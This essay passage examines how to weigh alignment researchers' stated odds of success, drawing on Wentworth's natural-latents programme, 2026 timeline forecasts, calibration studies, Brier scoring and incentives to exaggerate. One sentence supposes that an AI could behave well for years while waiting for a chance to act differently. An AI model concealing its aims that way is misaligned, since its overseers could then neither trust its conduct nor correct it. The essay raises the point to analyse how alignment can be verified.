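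The main result in *The Plan − 2023 Version* was the theory of natural latents. A natural latent is information that many parts of a system each carry separately, and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. For example, one can estimate the energy of a gas from almost any small region of it. Wentworth's earlier mathematics required infinite systems and worked poorly with approximations, and the theory of natural latents fixed both problems.

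He and his collaborator, David Lorell, then spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into a product. They wanted to build an image editor that could make changes such as moving one person's head by adjusting natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor did not work very well and they learned little from it, so Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake" in *The Plan − 2024 Update*.

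He lowered his odds in the same update, but for a different reason. Much of his optimism had come from the hope that the field would soon settle on shared questions and tools, and he had largely given up that hope. In 2022 he had given a 40% chance that the field would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By late 2024 he expected to do more of the work himself with Lorell. They estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to be "basically on track". Wentworth thought this was plausible because, by his estimate, working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

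The old figure is still easy to find. The notes to The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), for example, give a "greater than 50/50" chance of aligning AI in 10 to 15 years. Wentworth has withdrawn this figure, so it is not his current view.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem. He and Lorell were looking for the next one, and called the search "wide open, very exploratory". His 2021 schedule had the core concepts mostly finished by about the end of 2024. A year after that, he had one and did not know what the second would look like. The change in the field that he had expected by about 2026 had not happened either. Because he set these dates himself, missing them is better evidence against the original figure than any general doubt about theoretical research.

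Other researchers also disagree about how much natural latents are worth. Nate Soares of MIRI had studied Wentworth's earlier technical ideas and found them "oversold and underwhelming", though he admired Wentworth's intuitions and his willingness to tackle the whole problem. One commenter on the 2025 update complained that Wentworth was building a general theory from too few examples. Another guessed that 10,000 people in history had added at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts, later said the number might be nearer 1,000, and concluded that a complete theory was probably not close. The same commenter would very likely have put Wentworth among the ten people who best understand alignment.

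### How far a year without success should lower the odds

Suppose a programme starts with a 50% chance of success, spread evenly over ten years, and a 50% chance that it will never succeed. Each year then accounts for five percentage points. If five years pass without success, 25 of those points are gone. The other 25 remain, along with all 50 points for failure, so the chance of success is now

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) = 1/3.

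The chance falls slowly at first, to about 47% after one year, but is down to 17% after eight and 9% after nine. A proponent who keeps saying 50% must have received good news, moved the deadline or failed to update.

This calculation lowers the estimate too much for a plan that nobody expected to finish early. If only 10 of the 50 percentage points were assigned to success in the first five years, the chance of success after five years without it would be 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%. Wentworth's private schedule was eight years, so the lack of a finished solution by 2025 was very weak evidence against the plan. Evidence about a plan like this has to come from intermediate results.

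An intermediate result, however impressive, should raise the odds of success only if programmes that eventually fail are less likely to produce it than those that succeed. In the first example, the odds after five years are one to two. Suppose that 80% of programmes that eventually succeed would have reached a certain milestone by then, compared with 40% of those that fail. Reaching it doubles the odds to one to one, bringing the chance of success back to 50%. Missing it lowers the chance to about 14%.

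By this standard, new theorems are fairly weak evidence, since MIRI produced logical induction and still did not solve alignment. A working image editor would have been much stronger evidence, because people could have seen whether the theory picked out parts of a picture that made sense to them. But Wentworth and Lorell had tried the easiest and crudest method at every step, so the project might well have failed even if the theory was right. If the editor had a 20% chance of working in the case where the plan would succeed, and a 2% chance otherwise, a working editor would have raised the plan's chance of success from one in three to 83%, while the failure should lower it only to 29%.

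Proponents can make this kind of evidence more useful by naming their milestones in advance. Otherwise it is too easy to count whatever the programme happened to produce as the progress it needed.

### What a shorter deadline does to "in time"

This section has so far treated the deadline as fixed, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved it much earlier. The group forecasts when AI companies will have a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August even its most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every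 task before 2028.

Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

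A change like this lowers the odds of every programme that has to finish before the deadline, even if the research itself is unchanged. A new programme might have five percentage points of success in each of the next ten years, which gives it a 50% chance if it certainly has all ten. If there is instead an even chance that the deadline is only one year away, which is near the middle of the forecasters' range for expert-level AI, the programme's chance falls to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 27.5%.

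Wentworth had already split his forecast in a similar way. At the end of 2024 he thought AI that could improve itself was either two to three years away or about ten, depending on whether the excitement over the new "reasoning" models was justified. He guessed that it wasn't. The 2027 forecast falls within his shorter range, so it is relevant to his estimate. If he had given the two cases equal weight, with a 10% chance of success in the short one and 60% in the long one, his overall estimate would have been 35%. Someone who now puts 90% on the short case and keeps the same chances of success should estimate 15%.

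In both 2021 and 2023, Wentworth wrote that he would not change strategy much until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, when it would be time to build something from whatever researchers understood. If the new forecast is right, that time has come.

Expecting longer timelines has the opposite effect. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another agent foundations researcher, gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075. He could share all of Wentworth's doubts about the pace of research and still think the field would probably finish in time.

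*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), a post on Benson-Tilsen's blog, estimates how much finishing a plan earlier reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the plan would prevent a catastrophe once complete, finishing it *n* years sooner reduces the risk by about *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly chance of catastrophe around the time the plan would be finished. The post suggests a third to half a percentage point per year, so finishing in 2047 instead of 2050 would reduce the risk by 1 to 1.5 points. If most of the danger falls in the next few years, a year saved just before it arrives reduces the risk far more. But finishing in 2039 instead of 2040 would then reduce it hardly at all, because the catastrophe would probably have happened already.

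### Could AI do the missing research?

All this measures time in calendar years, but AI may let researchers do much more in each one. Suppose AI companies need four more years of work, at their old pace, to build a dangerous system. If AI doubles their speed, they will have it in two. But if AI also doubles the speed of agent foundations research, theorists will still complete four years' worth in that time. At five percentage points for each year's worth, their chance of success is 20%, the same as without the speedup. If AI speeds up the theory by only a fifth, they complete 2.4 years' worth, and the chance falls to 12%. The odds therefore depend on whether AI helps alignment theory as much as it helps AI development.

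AI assistance could help theory more than it has helped AI development. AI companies need scarce chips to run their experiments, and extra AI researchers don't supply those chips. Theorists mostly need good ideas and people to check them. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. A field that depends almost entirely on labour might therefore gain more. The threefold to fourfold gain that Wentworth and Lorell wanted no longer seems like a lot to ask of AI assistance.

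Wentworth has long doubted that handing alignment research to AI would solve the problem. He thinks the main limit is how well the people in charge understand alignment. In the 2023 version of his plan, he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert would not help that client much. Someone who doesn't know what a solution should look like may also be unable to tell a real advance from a plausible imitation. He accepts that if timelines are short, success will probably require AI to do much of the research, but he expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck.

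The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, had an exact statement and a proof that a computer could check. Some of Wentworth's open questions are approaching that form. For example, he asks why circuit diagrams, dependency graphs and most other technical diagrams share one basic format, and whether anyone can prove that it suits every high-level description. AI may well make quick progress on a question like that. He describes the question of how a trained network represents the world as much more open, and it is harder to say what would count as an answer. AI labour is a good reason not to lower the odds in proportion to the lost years, but on present evidence it does not justify raising them back to 50%.

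### Other agent foundations researchers

Few of Wentworth's colleagues have published odds, and the closest to a published figure is Vanessa Kosoy's rough, loosely defined 30%. Her deadline was also much later than most. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says she expects "multiple decades" to pass before AI poses an existential risk. She thinks MIRI turned to policy because it believed there was no time to develop the theory. She considers the theory the most important thing to work on anyway, because a successful policy would only buy time, which people would need to use for something. If her 30% assumed those decades, anyone who expects the dangerous systems in 2027 should put the odds much lower.

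Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, does not appear to have published odds of success. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he writes that his median forecast for superintelligence has moved between decades away and less than ten years away depending on which colleagues he had talked to, though he has lately leaned towards the shorter end. Any odds he gave of success before superintelligence arrives would vary just as widely, even if his opinion of the research never changed.

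In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, Thane Ruthenis was "fairly optimistic" about a timely solution. Ruthenis set a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. The 2025 date is more useful than "fairly optimistic" because it let others check the forecast five years before the deadline.

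## Checking whether such estimates can be calibrated

If ARC's programme fails, that will not show that Christiano's 10% was wrong, since he gave it a 90% chance of failing. Someone who had said 2% would have expected the same result with slightly more confidence. A funder who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should, after a failure, lower the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 48%. A success would raise it to 83%, but both figures imply that success is unlikely, so the funder will probably learn almost nothing.

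### How many failures it would take

Suppose proponents make a series of independent predictions, each with a stated 10% chance of coming true, and none does. If 10% is the right figure, ten predictions would all fail about 35% of the time. The chance that all fail first drops below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at 29 predictions (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047). If the true chance is 2%, all 29 would fail about 56% of the time (0.98<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.56).

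Even 29 claims, each given a 10% chance of success, might not reveal that the true odds were 2%. At 2%, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 29 would succeed. A single success would not clearly discredit the 10% estimates, because even if they were right, there would be about a 20% chance of one success or none.

No alignment researcher has started anything like 29 programmes. Pooling several people's claims would give a larger sample, but only a handful of proponents have published odds, and a pooled record is weak evidence about any one of them.

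The programmes' failures are also likely to be correlated. Suppose there are 29 programmes, each with a 10% chance of success, and a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives before any can finish. Each programme then has a 20% chance of success if there is enough time and no chance otherwise. If their outcomes are independent when there is enough time, the chance that all 29 fail is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>29</sup>, or about 50%, even though every proponent's estimate is correct. All 29 failing would therefore be weak evidence that the proponents had been overconfident.

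It may also be unclear whether a programme has succeeded. An AI that behaves well for years could be aligned, or it could be waiting for an opportunity to behave differently. ARC's definition of success includes accurate estimates on questions that nobody could settle by running the network on random inputs, so people would need another way to check them. If governments halt AI development, we may never find out whether a method would have worked on a superintelligence.

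Older long-range forecasts have similar problems. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to assess the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too imprecise to judge, and even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened.

### How well people forecast their own projects

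Researchers have scored forecasts by people in a similar position, whose own projects ended within months or a few years. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their predicted date, and fewer than half met the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

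In a second experiment, students predicted when they would finish ordinary academic work such as essays. On average they were 74% sure they would finish by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Students who had been told that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions were just as optimistic as the others, which suggests that the students believed their dates and were not just trying to make a good impression.

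When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and only 1% were about past problems. Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct this in students who were predicting when they would finish a computer assignment. Recalling how close to deadlines they usually finished did not make students significantly less optimistic. The bias disappeared only when they also had to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. Even then, the typical error stayed at about two days, because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. Wentworth made a similar correction when he allowed for overruns in his eight-year schedule. This may have made his estimate less biased, but the experiment gives no reason to think it made the estimate more precise.

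Other students, who saw a participant's plans or past record, were no more accurate than the participants. They predicted that the assignment would take 8.5 days, while the participants predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. So a critic who is more pessimistic than a proponent can be just as far from the truth. According to *Backward planning*, a later paper on making such predictions more realistic, researchers have since found that people underestimate completion times in many kinds of personal, academic and professional work.

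Students predicting essays are a long way from scientists predicting research. A closer comparison comes from Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials and got forecasts from 740. Each investigator gave the probability that the trial would produce a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on time. The researchers then waited for the results:

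| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Planned number of patients recruited | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Finished by the planned date | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were least wrong about the science. In about three-quarters of pairs of one trial that worked and one that didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher forecast. Their forecasts about the timetable were far worse, and hardly distinguished the trials that finished on time from those that didn't. The sample may exaggerate how much they overestimated the chance of finishing on time, since 27.3% of a wider set of 7,327 trials did so, but their forecast of 72% would have been far too high for those trials as well. Only a sixth of the investigators replied, and they had no incentive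 to think hard about their answers.

This matters for alignment because most of the estimates are for success before a deadline. A proponent may judge fairly well whether a theory is sound but still be badly wrong about when it will be ready. Davidad and Wentworth both missed milestones, which fits this pattern, though two cases are weak evidence.

Company founders also resemble proponents because they have staked years of work on a plan of their own. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports how 2,994 people in the United States who had recently become business owners rated the odds that their business would succeed. Their average rating was 8.1 out of 10, and a third of them gave a 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of 5.9. 68% thought their own odds were better than those of similar firms, and only 5% thought they were worse.

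Previous studies had found that half or more of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. That doesn't prove the owners wrong, since selling a business can be a success, the question left "success" undefined, and Cooper and colleagues had not yet followed these firms over time. But the owners' optimism was almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave. The researchers suspected that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. If alignment researchers do the same, a higher estimate from one proponent is weak evidence that their programme is better.

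### Do these findings apply to long shots?

Most of the students, investigators and business owners expected to succeed. Christiano thinks ARC will probably fail, so he has already avoided their most obvious mistake, and it isn't clear how much lower his estimate of its chances should be.

Christiano's 10% could be corrected by as much as the clinical investigators' forecasts needed, using odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The investigators' average forecast of the scientific result implied odds about 1.9 times too high, and dividing Christiano's odds by 1.9 would turn his 10% into roughly 5%. Their odds on timing were about 17 times too high, which would turn 10% into 0.7%. The two corrected estimates differ eightfold, and neither correction comes from people who were forecasting long shots.

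Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has checked some of its staff's low-probability predictions against outcomes. Staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a group will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that they had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 as true or false. Staff gave the predictions at 10% or below an average probability of 6%, and 12% of them came true. Events that staff had thought more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of these.

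So the staff's low probabilities were, if anything, too low. However, there may have been as few as 40 low predictions, and the whole difference would then come from two or three events. Some predictions were about things going wrong, since staff were invited on the form to turn their worries into forecasts. An unlikely event that happened could have been a grant's failure, so the result does not show that staff underrated long-shot successes.

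Caution is also needed because the staff recommended the grants but did not carry them out, so their position was only partly like a proponent's. They usually scored their own predictions, and only 13% of all their predictions were for four or more years ahead. Nobody seems to have scored a large set of 10% estimates that people made about their own research programmes, and without that evidence one can't correct Christiano's figure with any confidence.

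### Why AI company leaders did better

Recent forecasts of AI progress seem to support listening to the most enthusiastic insiders, although these studies might suggest ignoring them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

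Some errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years later.

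Other forecasters did better and did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

This does not show that insiders are generally right about their own projects, because a forecast about a field comes true if anyone in it succeeds. If 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of reaching a target, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Someone could therefore forecast the field accurately even if all 20 team leaders were wildly overconfident. The failures of individual laboratories hardly affected Todd's scores for predictions about AI in general, but a forecast about ARC concerns the success or failure of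 a single organisation.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from past scores on AI benchmarks. Todd attributes several of his misses to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. ARC has no comparable series of rising scores that tracks progress towards a full explanation of a large network, so forecasters have no such trend to extrapolate.

Company leaders forecast well even though they were partly forecasting their own work. But AI companies had far more money and computing power than any alignment programme, and could try many methods at once. People also hear most from the leaders of companies that survived. The average score for the founders of all AI companies that started at the same time would probably be closer to that of the business owners.

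Todd's results are rather bad news for proponents of slow theoretical work. If most people underestimated the speed of AI progress, a proponent who relied on their forecasts probably allowed too much time. This lowers the chance of finishing before the deadline unless AI also speeds up alignment research.

Knowing a field does not always make someone better at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Both groups did much better than the public, but neither beat simple algorithms.

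### Scoring forecasts of interim results

Since the final claim can't be scored in time to be useful, proponents can forecast results they expect along the way. Each forecast needs a probability, a date and an outcome that others can recognise. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier rule, which squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and averages the results over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

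Suppose a proponent of mechanistic explanation makes three forecasts in January, and only the first comes true:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method beats sampling on 16-layer random networks by March | 80% | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| It explains a tiny trained network by June | 50% | 0 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| It explains a small language model by December | 10% | 0 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

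The score is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.10. A colleague who gave the same three events 90%, 80% and 50% would score 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% each time.

The rule gives people a reason to state what they think. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance, their expected score is 0.21 if they say 30%. Saying 50% to sound confident, or 10% to sound modest, would worsen it to 0.25.

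By this rule, the clinical investigators scored 0.25 on their trials' main results, 0.38 on recruitment and 0.52 on finishing on time. Answering 50% every time would have given them the same score on main results and much better scores on the other two. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, which Prieto calls "rather modest". Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated but did not distinguish very sharply between events that happened and events that didn't. Prieto notes that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes.

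Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but interim forecasts can provide useful evidence much sooner than long shots can. Suppose a proponent makes 20 independent forecasts at 70%, and no more than ten come true. The chance of that is less than 5% if such forecasts come true 70% of the time, but 87% if they come true 40% of the time. A research group could make 20 such forecasts in a year or two, and they would reveal this kind of overconfidence far more reliably than 29 failed programmes would distinguish a 10% chance of success from a 2% chance.

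Forecasts near the middle of the scale are the most useful for checking calibration, because errors near the ends barely worsen the Brier score. If an event's true chance is 2%, forecasting 10% instead worsens the expected score by only 0.0064, but a funder relying on that forecast would expect five times the benefit.

Some proponents have come close to making forecasts of this kind. Christiano gave a "significant" chance that ARC will learn within 6 to 12 months if it is going to fail. That forecast has a time limit, but it can't be scored without a numerical probability.

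### When good scores mean little

A proponent can get an excellent Brier score by choosing easy milestones. Someone who gives a 95% chance to publishing a paper by the end of the year, and then publishes it, scores 0.0025. Twenty such forecasts would show that the proponent can predict their own publications, but would be little evidence that they can predict anything else. Forecasters may also choose easy questions without meaning to. Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its shorter-range ones, and Prieto suggests this may be because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard to predict.

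It helps if someone else chooses the questions, as Shulman wanted to do with MIRI's plans in 2013. It also helps if outsiders forecast the same events, because a score of 0.10 is impressive only if other people found them hard to predict. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, publishes forecasts about the grants it recommends and has put some of them on the forecasting platform Metaculus for outside feedback. An alignment group could do the same with its research milestones, but they would have to be worded clearly enough for outsiders to judge whether they had been met, unlike davidad's "infra-Bayesian Super Mario".

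A harder problem is that a milestone may have little to do with final success. If Soares had put 80% on MIRI making serious progress on at least one of the five open problems he named in 2015, he would have scored 0.04, but MIRI did not solve alignment.

A proponent can reduce this problem by saying in advance how each milestone would change the programme's overall chance of success. Suppose someone gives a programme a 10% chance of success and a milestone a 30% chance of being reached, and says that reaching it would raise the programme's chance to 25%. Missing it must then lower that chance to about 3.6%, because 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.6% is 10%. If reaching the milestone would raise the chance only from 10% to 11%, funders can see that it is a poor test of the programme, however hard it is to reach.

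Outsiders could still dispute the 25% even after the milestone was scored. Good calibration on milestones also doesn't guarantee good judgement about long shots. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably accurate over most of the scale, but their forecasts above 90% were far too confident. Someone whose 40% and 60% forecasts come true at the right rate deserves some trust as a judge of research, but when they put the chance of success at 10%, the true chance could still be 2%.

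## Allowing for motives that raise or lower the figure

Scoring people's forecasts measures their judgement only if they say what they believe, and proponents have reasons not to. They need money and staff, which is a reason to give a high figure, and they have reputations to protect, which is often a reason to give a low one. Even a proponent who ignores these incentives may give too high a figure, because people tend to join the programmes they overrate.

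### Money, recruitment and morale

A funder that sets a minimum expected return gives some proponents a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, the funder would approve the risky grant at any chance of success above 4%. A proponent who believed the chance was 3% would get the grant approved by saying 10%, but one who believed it was 6% would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the funder would approve the grant anyway.

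Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment researchers exaggerate to funders. The best evidence comes from public works, where the true costs eventually become known. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases and were 28% higher on average. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argue that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes in that time. For that reason, the researchers mostly blame lying by people who wanted their projects approved, though they acknowledge that this is not final proof.

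In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2013) describes interviews with people who had worked on large British transport projects. One planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. American planners had earlier told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, though Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial. When funders choose projects by their forecasts, the projects with the most exaggerated forecasts tend to win and then perform worst. A funder who ranked alignment programmes by their proponents' own odds of success would run the same risk.

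Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, reports that executives in transport projects faced heavy pressure to make optimistic forecasts and only minor penalties for making them. The penalties are probably even weaker in alignment, because a programme's failure doesn't discredit a forecast of a 10% chance of success the way an overspend discredits a railway's budget.

Recruitment creates a similar pressure. Christiano gave ARC's 10% estimate in a post that also advertised for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research, and he used the estimate to argue that few other jobs were as valuable. Many of his readers compare jobs by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving much of alignment would attract them, even though a 90% chance of failure would put off most job seekers. He therefore had a reason not to go much lower.

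He could also have given no figure. *ARC is hiring*, the Alignment Research Center's notice for jobs starting in early 2022, describes the work and the salaries but gives no odds of success. He volunteered a number that critics could hold him to, which is mild evidence of candour.

Leaders may also exaggerate to keep up morale, and this can raise the real chance of success somewhat if people work harder when they are hopeful, as Yudkowsky did. Suppose a team has a 6% chance of success if its members believe it has 6%, and an 8% chance if they believe it has 20%. A leader who convinces them of 20% has improved their chances, but a funder should still use 8%.

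### Why people join programmes they overrate

Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of success on all the available evidence, and 100 researchers each give an honest estimate of that chance. 1% is the estimate of 25 researchers, 4% of 50 and 11% of the other 25, so their average is correct. If only those who see at least a 10% chance join, everyone in the programme will say 11%, more than twice the correct figure.

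Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that even rational people can be overoptimistic if they start with different beliefs from one another. Someone who picks the option they think has the best chance of success is more likely to pick one they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. They also tend to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on circumstances.

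In the four studies in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they didn't know about this effect, and were too optimistic about the options they chose. Cooper and colleagues suspected that business owners exaggerate an option's merits after choosing it. With this effect, the overestimate comes before the choice and helps cause it, so asking researchers for their odds before they join would not remove it.

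Selection also weakens the case that transport planners were lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, took 461 road and rail projects proposed in Sweden and treated their listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then simulated forecasts with random errors that were unbiased across all the projects, and selected the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%. At 50%, both rose to around 30%, so honest mistakes could produce overruns as large as those Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Because selection happens again with every project, it could also explain why 70 years of experience made no difference.

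Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some planners deceive people, but argue that the overruns can't prove it. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) says nobody seriously disputes that psychological and political biases exist, but that it is still unclear how much they contribute.

The bias in the simulations grew as selection became stricter. With a standard deviation of 40%, costs were nearly 40% higher than forecast when only one project in ten was selected. By the same logic, if almost everyone who examines a programme decides against joining, the figures given by the few who do join need a larger discount. The selected projects were still much better on average than projects picked at random, so a programme that attracts well-informed researchers is probably better than one that doesn't, even if those researchers all overrate it.

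### Modesty, embarrassment and the case for a pause

A proponent whose programme fails may look foolish for having given it a 50% chance of success, but not for having given it 10%. Someone who privately believes 30% therefore has a reason to say 10%, especially if modest figures sound more scientific to their colleagues.

The most direct account of this kind of pressure concerns p(doom) and AI timelines rather than a programme's odds of success. A participant in a 2020 survey of AI safety and strategy researchers later recalled feeling odd about answering 65% to questions where respected peers would probably say 10%. The participant gave honest figures anyway, partly because they believed the survey was anonymous. But in two conversations with people likely to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon, the participant noticed giving lower figures than usual without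 meaning to. This is one person's recollection, though it shows how people can adjust their figures to suit an audience without deciding to mislead.

People who want to sound moderate can make humanity's prospects look better or worse than they believe them to be. They make them look better if they lower their p(doom) to avoid seeming alarmist, but worse if they lower the odds of their own programme succeeding to avoid seeming arrogant.

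A low figure can also help a cause. Anyone who wants governments to halt AI development has a reason to say that alignment research will fail, and MIRI has had that reason since it put policy ahead of research in 2024. But its leaders had lost hope in their main research push by 2020, so the wish to win support for a halt probably didn't cause their pessimism. It may now discourage them from becoming more hopeful.

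Some transport planners have said they underestimated costs for the public's benefit, because contractors would waste a larger budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a false estimate still sends money to the wrong projects. Understating the odds that alignment research will succeed, in order to win support for a pause, could do similar harm, since funders might cut the research needed during the pause.

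### The pull towards 10%

Together, these pressures favour a figure near 10%, which is high enough to avoid the charge of chasing tiny probabilities, as Yudkowsky wanted to do when he called MIRI's chances "medium", and low enough that failure would not discredit it. A proponent who privately believes 2% has a reason to say 10%, and so does one who believes 30%. A funder who hears 10% from both can't tell them apart, although for the same payoff the second programme has fifteen times the expected value of the first.

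This doesn't mean that a proponent who says 10% is insincere. Few people join a programme that they give a 0.1% chance, and few problems this hard deserve 90%, so many honest estimates will also be near 10%. People also like round numbers. Suppose one proponent in five adjusts their figure for effect, and 60% of those say 10%, compared with 30% of sincere proponents. Hearing 10% then raises the chance that the figure is adjusted from 20% to 33%, since 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) is a third. The figure is still twice as likely to be sincere as adjusted. If it is adjusted, we can't tell from the number alone whether the proponent raised or lowered it.

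The published figures don't cluster much either. Soares said above 1%, Kosoy 30% and Wentworth better than 50%.

### Deliberate shading and honest bias

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberate, from optimism bias, which is not. He and Kahneman argued in 2003 about which bias explains bad forecasts, and later agreed that both do. Optimism bias explains most of the error when little is at stake, as in most laboratory experiments, but strategic misrepresentation becomes more important when the stakes and political pressure are high, as in a decision to build a subway.

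Alignment programmes are probably somewhere in between. Their budgets are tiny compared with a subway's, but a small group may depend on a few funders to survive.

Honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration need different remedies. Flyvbjerg argued that honest optimists will welcome an outside view once they see the need for it, while people who exaggerate on purpose do not want to be corrected.

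| Why the figure is wrong | Does the proponent privately believe it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate shading | No | Penalties for misleading forecasts |
| Unnoticed shifts to suit an audience | Not always | Writing the figure down before talking to anyone |
| Honest optimism | Yes | Comparison with similar projects |
| Self-selection | Yes | Asking people who examined the programme and didn't join |

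Independent review can help with more than one of these. Eliasson cites research showing that Norway greatly reduced its cost overruns by having outsiders check the initial estimates.

Some misleading statements are harder to classify. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues consider this a deception, because the estimate assumed that everything would go to plan and investors would have thought it described the likely outcome. A proponent could similarly mislead a funder by giving the chance that a theory is right, knowing that the funder will take it as the chance of preventing a catastrophe.

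### Tests of sincerity

A reader can compare what a proponent tells different audiences. If someone tells donors 20% and colleagues 5%, they have probably adjusted at least one figure to influence the people hearing it. Christiano does fairly well on this test, since the 10% he gave recruits is no higher than the range Matolcsi remembers ARC's staff using among themselves. But leaders who want to keep up morale may exaggerate in private too.

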